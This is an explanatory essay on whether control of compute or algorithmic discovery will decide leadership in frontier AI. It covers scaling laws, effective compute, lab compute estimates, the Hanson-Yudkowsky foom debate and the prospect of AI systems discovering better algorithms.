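# Compute or algorithms: what will decide leadership in frontier AI, and what happens if AI systems discover better algorithms

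## What compute and algorithms each contribute to an AI system

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and making one takes both compute and algorithms. Compute is the work that chips in data centres can do, measured in arithmetic operations, number of chips, or money spent on buying and running them. Algorithms, in the broad sense used here, are the design of the model, the procedure for training it, and the choice and preparation of its training data. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that developers can make a model more capable by using more compute or more efficient algorithms. Companies now spend tens of billions of dollars on compute, and AI systems have begun to do some of the work of improving algorithms.

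### How developers make and use a model

The leading systems are large language models. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the network a huge body of text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, since all of these help with the prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what this simple process produces.

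In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The AI researcher Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that supplies tools, files and instructions.

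Running the finished model is called inference. Every token of output requires computation, so a long answer takes more compute than a short one. Reasoning models use even more because they generate a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer.

### Where the compute goes

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of the cost of an AI system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Serving customers cost about another $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. These are estimates for one company in one year, but Epoch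 AI has since found other laboratories that also spend most of their research and development compute outside the final runs. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

Research compute is the compute a company uses for experiments, rather than for training the final model or serving customers. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that researchers come up with ideas and write the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. Researchers need compute to find out whether their ideas work, and the chips sit idle or run useless experiments if there are no good ideas to test.

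The newest use of compute is to run AI workers inside the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research, and models can now take on tasks in both. These workers use compute both for their own inference and for the experiments they propose, and the experiments may use much more. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

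*My picture of the present in AI* describes these inputs as nested. Engineering is one part of research labour. Research labour and experiment compute together produce better algorithms, which combine with more training compute and more spending on data to produce better models. A tool that doubles the speed of engineering therefore does not double the speed of AI progress.

### The scaling curve

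To measure how much a given amount of compute improves a model, researchers need a measure of model quality. The oldest one in regular use is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. In Raschka's example, the model is given the first three words of "I really like chocolate" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. Pretraining loss is the average of this value over every token in a long "held-out" text, which the developer kept out of the training data. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30, so lower is better.

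Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported the pattern across model size, dataset size and training compute, and later work has found similar regularities in images as well as text. The textbook form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives it, is

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute and L(C) is the resulting loss. L∞ is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve above that floor, and the exponent α sets how fast the curve falls.

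The exponent is small for language models, so each further improvement takes a large multiple of compute. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the floor is 1.0, a run of 10²⁴ operations gives a loss of 2.0, and α is 0.05. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.89, and halving the distance to the floor would take about a million times the compute. For comparison, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan.

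The formula summarizes experiments and is not a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local model, because different experimental set-ups give different slopes. Nobody has settled why the curve has this shape. One popular suggestion, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines, is that it comes from power laws already present in language, such as the way word frequencies fall off from common words to rare ones. Predicting text is also different from doing useful tasks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) narrowed this gap somewhat in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They found that a simple power law also describes how accuracy on several popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) improves with the training budget, provided the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed.

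### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A better algorithm moves the whole curve. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), draws ability against training compute and shows an improvement as a shift to the left: the model reaches the same ability with less compute. The size of the shift is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. With the invented numbers from above, a method that needs half as much compute as the old one gives these losses:

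| Training compute (operations) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 10²⁴ | 2.000 | 1.966 |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.966 | 1.933 |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.933 | 1.901 |

Each figure in the right-hand column is the old method's figure from one row further down, where the compute is double.

Suppose a company plans to train a model on 50,000 chips for 100 days, and a researcher then finds the method in the table. The company can finish the planned model in 50 days, or use the full 100 days to train a model that would have taken 100,000 chips under the old method. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The new method doubles the effective compute of this run without the company buying more chips.

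For a company with 50,000 chips, a method that halves the compute needed for training is equivalent to another 50,000 chips only during the training run. The extra chips could also serve customers or run experiments after training, whereas the method does not automatically reduce the compute needed to run the trained model. The company can reuse the method on every later training run, but other companies can copy it. Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so when everyone uses the same method, the company with the most chips makes the largest absolute gain. A rival with 500,000 chips that learns the method gains the equivalent of 500,000 more, and the ratio between the two companies stays at ten to one. If the smaller company keeps the method secret, the ratio falls to five to one.

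The usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency include gains from better data as well as from better model designs, since both let a model reach a given ability with less compute. How fast this total rises each year is very uncertain. Compute and algorithms are also harder to separate than the multiplication suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that better model designs probably contributed most by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and communication between chips slows the work, and much research on model design has gone into solving these problems. Some methods also have an advantage that grows with the size of the run, which makes the curve steeper as well as shifting it.

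Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also fits the definition poorly. It can cut the compute needed to reach a level of ability that other models have already reached by a large factor. But as Ho points out, it does not let a developer at the frontier reach a higher level with the same compute, because the stronger model has to exist first.

### Measuring ability after pretraining

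Loss can still show improvement after models start to get every question on a test right. OpenAI published its own loss figures in November 2026. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Loss is harder to compare between companies because, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, differences in datasets and in tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, change the score. For instance, a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so its average loss per token will tend to be higher even if the model is no worse.

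The larger problem is that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Total training compute can also be misleading. GPT-5 used less than the earlier GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

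Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare finished models on one scale, using results from 41 benchmarks. A plain average would not work, because few models have been tested on every benchmark and older benchmarks are too easy to separate newer models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. It uses overlapping results to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, and a model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

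ECI scores are good for ranking models but less good for measuring how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has the equal steps of a thermometer, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. This matters for claims that progress is speeding up, which depend on the size of the steps.

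### What it means to lead

People who argue about leadership in AI often mean different things by it, the most obvious being having the best model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But even in this narrow sense, the leader depends on the task. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 on the software engineering version, 164 to 167.

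A lead can also mean the time rivals take to match what the leader can do. A company might hold first place for years without ever being more than a few weeks ahead. Epoch AI judged in its review of 2025 that abilities appearing at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

Leadership can also be measured by the amount of AI work performed. A company with the second-best model and five times the chips may get more done, for customers or in its own laboratories, than the company with the best model. No laboratory dominates by this measure. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, and that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used 10–15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025.

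Compute can also be a source of revenue and state power. SpaceX earns money by renting part of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which run their models on it. A government can use control over compute to hold back a rival country's progress, as Barnett notes, even if it has no model of its own.

Compute and algorithms may well decide different kinds of leadership. A secret method could put a fairly small company's model at the top of the rankings, and how long it led would depend on how long the method stayed secret. But the company might not have enough chips to serve the customers who wanted the model, or to run many copies of it as researchers.

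Some argue that whoever controls the computing power will lead in frontier AI, and others that whoever finds the better algorithm will. A third view is that AI systems will themselves discover better algorithms, causing surges of growth that mainly benefit whoever controls the computing power.

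## The case that control of compute will decide leadership

Much of the case for compute goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first. Then computation became cheaper, and simpler methods that could use far more of it overtook those programs. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that combined search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words,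 phonemes and the vocal tract.

The essay compares methods and doesn't discuss companies. Search and learning are themselves algorithms that somebody had to find, and falling chip prices helped everyone. So the essay is good evidence that AI progress needs compute, but weaker evidence that whoever has the most compute will lead.

The argument over whether compute or algorithms matter more in AI is at least 50 years old. The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since the 1970s that machine ability follows hardware. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls trying to do simple stereo vision on a mainframe that was far too slow. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

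Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain. A computer running one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could track a white line, and one running 100 MIPS could follow a road. The human retina makes about a million edge or motion detections ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. The date looks good in hindsight, but the method is crude, and an estimate of the hardware required doesn't settle who will find the right program to run on it.

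### From cheap computation to scarce chips

This history supports a prediction about companies only if there is a reason why compute would give a company something its rivals cannot get. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) provides one. Chips are rival goods, because two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. They are also excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it. A published algorithm is neither rival nor excludable. Anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

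The contrast is weaker for methods that companies keep secret, and the same paper predicts that frontier companies will share less about theirs. But researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers continue to move between the leading laboratories despite enormous pay and vast computing resources. Rivals can also work backwards from a result. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release, although its makers had published limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months.

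Leaks might not help small companies most. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models why. More efficient training lets a company with a moderate budget afford an ability it previously couldn't, but the largest investor also gains and reaches each new ability first. This result holds only if everyone gets the improvement.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attached a similar condition at a conference in June 2026. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reports him suggesting that the laboratory with the most compute will win if models keep improving fast and roughly in sync across laboratories. Most of the disagreement with people who favour algorithms is about whether that condition will hold.

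Compute may also help a company find the methods in the first place. Brockman told Kim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that every team at OpenAI has people whose productivity depends directly on their compute, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets it. Epoch AI's article adds that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use. I think this is weak evidence for the importance of compute, since the same companies could also pay for the best researchers.

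The experiments behind a great idea can also require little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that those behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 chip running at a realistic speed could perform in a little over a day. A training run of 10²⁵ operations uses 250,000 times as much. However, a University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI found that the largest algorithmic advances have historically needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

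The last step of the argument is the "flywheel" that OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), describes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*: compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and customers pay for more compute. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Capacity and revenue grew at similar rates, but they would have done so just as well if popular products were bringing in the money for chips.

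Anthropic's revenue has tracked its capacity much less closely. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in early April 2026, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's capacity would take all of 2026 to double or triple. The estimate comes from a memo to OpenAI's investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", which argued that "compute is now a product constraint". OpenAI had a motive to emphasize compute, since it sent the memo after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model called Mythos (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic*, 2026).

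Still, there was a real shortage of compute. Kim complained that Claude often went down under the demand. A company with a popular model could relieve a shortage by buying more compute, but at a high price. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter, $5 billion of short-term compute helped turn Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

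### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The estimates are in millions of H100-equivalents, and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Laboratory | Median estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
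| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest runs smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, image generators and much else.

The leading companies' share of the world's compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. By contrast, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of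 the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the large cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, and reported that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that some companies in the industry were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. By November 2026, Anthropic itself had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter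 revenue.

### Owners, renters and everyone upstream

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If control means being able to stop others from using a chip, these five companies control most AI compute.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. These companies supply Anthropic, compete with it, invest in it and buy its models. Anthropic has started to arrange its own data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct, but partners will provide the sites and power, and Anthropic will lease the compute. OpenAI is less concerned about owning its compute. *Building abundant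 intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that the company can "own, partner, or buy", and puts as much weight on getting more from each chip. One round of software improvements, for example, cut OpenAI's cost of serving its models by 20%.

Rental contracts also differ in how much control they give the developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company offers Claude or GPT models to its own customers, the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but that either side can cancel. The risk of cancellation makes this capacity less valuable in a race for leadership than capacity nobody can take back.

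Chip designers and manufacturers have little control over chips they have already delivered, but they influence who gets the next ones. Nvidia has roughly 85% of the market for graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip (Capri, 2026, *The AI race isn’t about models, it’s about infrastructure*). Google can use its own chips, called TPUs, instead. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. Nvidia depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips and on SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea for memory. Epoch AI found that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, limited AI chip production in 2025.

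Governments can overrule all of these companies by refusing export licences. Capri argues that the United States will stay dominant as long as it controls the infrastructure, and cites US regulators' 2020 decision to block the Hong Kong section of an undersea cable backed by Google and Meta. Some 13,000 kilometres of cable that the companies had already laid went unused. Capri expects Taiwan and South Korea not to use their own position as a weapon, but that political forecast could be wrong. A government with power over chips can still lack chips to use. OpenAI's Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of Congress that compute is a nation's most critical resource for determining its own future, and urged them to secure a dedicated supply for federal agencies. OpenAI would benefit from that supply because it sells models to those agencies.

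A laboratory that rents compute controls it from month to month, but over several years the owners, the chip supply chain and governments matter more. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet the two top-scoring models in September 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent theirs. The claim that control of compute will decide leadership therefore fits the record better if "control" means assured access to compute for frontier AI, whether owned or rented.

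### Laboratories with chips but without the best model

Meta fits this argument poorly. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as spending heavily to try to catch up.

A good but incomplete explanation for Meta's lag is that many of its chips were used to select advertisements and Instagram posts. Outside estimates in mid-2025 gave recommendation systems about half of the company's compute, and Meta did not turn decisively towards frontier AI until late that year. But the compute estimate for Meta's frontier laboratory alone is close to the one for Anthropic, with heavily overlapping ranges, and Anthropic had models at or near the top. Meta also offered researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", so it evidently did not expect chips alone to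 close the gap.

xAI's story is stranger. Epoch AI judged that its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were probably inefficient for their size. In 2026 the company agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Someone who believes in compute can point out that Anthropic badly needed the chips and that their owner is being paid handsomely for them. But the chips went to the company whose models were in demand. Some of the link between compute and leadership therefore runs backwards: a company with a popular model earns the money to rent a rival's data centre.

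These cases count against the idea that the laboratory with the most chips will always have the best model. Among the top five, where the largest estimate is less than three times the smallest, other factors clearly affect the order. But Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that laboratories so far behind probably cannot make up the difference through efficiency unless there is a big algorithmic breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

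## The case that algorithmic discovery will decide leadership

Epoch AI estimates that the five leading laboratories differed by less than a factor of three in compute at the end of 2025. A secret method that let one of them train models with a tenth of the compute would outweigh any difference in chips between them. Algorithms could therefore decide leadership even if compute is important. Anthropic's Kaplan, who calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities.

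A company could get ahead by finding one algorithm that makes current methods obsolete, or by finding small improvements a little faster than its rivals, year after year. Only such a breakthrough could plausibly put a small newcomer in front. Small improvements matter more among companies that already have plenty of chips.

### One decisive algorithm

In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a small team with a key insight could overtake the rest of the world. The exchange became known as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, after "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a sudden jump in a single AI system's abilities.

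Yudkowsky argued that, until now, the processes that make improvements have hardly changed themselves. Natural selection produced the human brain but still works in almost the same way, and scientists improve their tools but can't redesign their own brains. An AI that understood its own design could improve its ability to make further improvements. Little would happen if the AI were too weak, but above some threshold each improvement would make the next one easier, and its abilities would grow rapidly. Yudkowsky compared this to a runaway nuclear reaction, in which the output of neutrons can double in a tenth of a second even though each generation is only 0.06% larger than the last.

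He also had reasons to think one team would keep the gains. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same architecture, so a modest change in design can apparently make an enormous difference. And an improvement to one AI would be hard to transplant into another with a different design.

Hanson preferred to reason from economic history. He thought farming came from many accumulated innovations in managing plants and animals, and industry from networks of specialists, and that neither came from a new way of thinking. He distrusted theories that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that many theories fit the same history, so fitting the past doesn't make a theory a reliable guide to something new. They never settled this disagreement about method, and much of the rest of their debate depended on it.

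Hanson later compared the scenario to "a super-villain comic book plot" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He raised 15 objections, including that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research, that new architectures were becoming rarer, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He also suggested that a brain is like a city, where the overall plan matters less than having many details that work well.

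The transformer appeared the next year, which weakened Hanson's point about architecture. But it also weakened Yudkowsky's claim that improvements would stay with one team, because nearly every language-model developer adopted the design. Neither result settles what would happen if an AI redesigned itself.

### The brain as evidence

People could also discover a decisive algorithm without any AI improving itself. The main reason to think one exists is that the human brain learns from far less data than a language model does. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip can draw 700.

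Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), suggested in an interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, that people may have a better learning method than models, which would explain the data gap. He points out that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text in a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply. A teenager can also learn to drive in about ten hours. He accepts that evolution has already done most of the learning for vision and movement, but people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

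The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes much further. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His reasons are that the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one brain design. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm, and that an AI built on the same principles could teach itself new jobs as people do.

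He guesses that one consumer gaming chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could train it from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, making it far better than people at nearly everything might take 0–30 person-years of further research, and at most about two years. He says AI 2027 forecasts that the same progress will take millions of person-years of research.

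The brain proves that a learning system can be much more efficient with data than today's models, but not that anyone is close to finding the algorithm. Decades of work on the cortex have produced dozens of conflicting theories, as Byrnes himself says, and none has led to a useful AI system. The brain's low power use is even weaker evidence, because it may owe a lot to the brain's physical construction, which better software would not reproduce. Sutskever also acknowledges that neurons may do more computing than people think. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* adds that an algorithm with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. Next-word prediction is a simple idea, but making it work well took years of engineering.

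Byrnes explains why nobody has found the algorithm yet by noting that some good ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, go unnoticed for a long time. He concedes that this is rare when so much money is at stake. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem with a $1 million prize that was still unsolved when he wrote. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Byrnes had expected language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines and programming tools, which is now much harder to believe.

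### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever's version of the argument is more moderate and applies directly to companies. He divides recent AI history into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025. Scaling attracted companies as a low-risk way to spend money because more compute and data would reliably give a better model. But text for pretraining is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. So he expects a return to research, "just with big computers".

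He thinks the field now has more companies than ideas, and that testing an idea doesn't take the largest computers. The experiments behind the transformer were small, and AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed only two graphics chips.

Patel asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer, since the transformer's value became clear only as people tried it at larger and larger scales. He also pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that large companies spread their compute over products, customers and many lines of research, so the gap is much smaller for any one idea. This was a fair answer for a company with $3 billion in 2025, but even a small share of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would pay for many experiments.

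SSI has not yet provided much evidence either way. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) says that little is known about the company beyond its funding. Sutskever said it had made "quite good progress" but would not describe its main ideas, because companies no longer discuss such things freely. Ten months later, neither SSI nor any other new research laboratory had a model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but this isn't a fair test of SSI, which planned to do its research before competing for customers. Sutskever thought a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

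### A steady lead in small improvements

Small algorithmic improvements could decide leadership without any new theory of intelligence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", changes that give the same result for less compute. Many cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and a very few by a factor of 10. Ten improvements of 1.2 multiply to 6.2, and five multiply to 2.5. A company that found ten while its rival found five would therefore get about 2.5 times as much from each chip, an advantage nearly as large as the gap in compute between the first and fifth laboratories. If the rival learned one of the ten, it would recover only a small part of the difference.

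Whether anyone can build such a lead depends on where the improvements come from. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts them into five kinds:

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core learning method | Network design, training procedure | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer itself |
| Longer context | Ways for a model to take in more text at once | Very important, but no figure |
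| Fitting software to hardware | Less precise arithmetic, better division of work between chips | Perhaps 20× over a hasty first version, with a firm ceiling |
| Data | Material written by experts, better filtering, text from stronger models | Large, but hard to put a general figure on |
| New kinds of training and use | Learning from human ratings, long reasoning before an answer, tools | Important, but not measurable as efficiency |

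Byrnes gets his figure for core methods by multiplying rough estimates. He allows a factor of 2 to 3 for mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token, less than 1.5 for five other well-known changes combined, and 2 for tricks that the main study of the subject left out. The product is at most 9 over about eight years, or roughly 30% a year. At that rate, a company a year behind on core methods could catch up by using about 30% more compute.

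Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He guesses, plausibly, that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better core methods for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational material.

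Better data may give a company a more durable advantage than better network design, since a rival can't get it by reading a paper. But companies spend billions of dollars a year on human experts to produce it, so the advantage comes partly from wealth. Fitting software to hardware gives a company even less of a lead. Suppose a company buys more chips, and communication problems cut its use of their capacity from 60% to 40%. Engineering may bring it back to 60%, which is essential but only restores the efficiency the company had before.

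Amodei gives a much higher rate than Byrnes, about fourfold a year for all such improvements together. If he is right, a year's delay would set a company back by more than the whole difference in compute between the top five. Byrnes does not believe the figure, because seven years at that pace would make training about 16,000 times more efficient. He suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice, once as better algorithms and once as more compute. I would not put much weight on Byrnes's figure either. He admits that he has never trained a language model, and he can count only public methods, which leaves out the secret ones that would give a company a lead.

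The last row of the table also deserves weight, even though it has no number. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, and it is closer to a breakthrough than to one of Amodei's small multipliers.

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes past efficiency gains largely to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Its account supports the idea of a steady lead better than Byrnes's does. Byrnes thinks his evidence slightly favours an older view, that researchers quickly get close to the best result their data and hardware allow, and then stay near it until somebody finds a quite different approach. If he is right, rivals will keep catching up on small improvements, but a new kind of algorithm could still change who leads.

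### Who profited from the transformer and reasoning models

The transformer is the best available test of whether a great discovery makes its inventor the leader. Google researchers published it in 2017. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, notes that five years passed before ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. ChatGPT came from OpenAI. Google is still one of the strongest AI companies, but in September 2026 it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic despite its enormous wealth and its own chips. The invention itself does not seem to have given Google a lasting lead.

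Google gave the method away, and a company that made such a discovery today would probably keep it secret. OpenAI was much more secretive about o1, but its head start still lasted only months. Two years later it again had the top-scoring model, but its lead was narrow and its main rivals had reasoning models of their own. Secrecy may not be enough because, as Sutskever explains, once a company releases something new, its rivals know that it is possible, even if they don't know how it works. He expects competitors to respond to the next big advance by producing something similar and pushing prices down.

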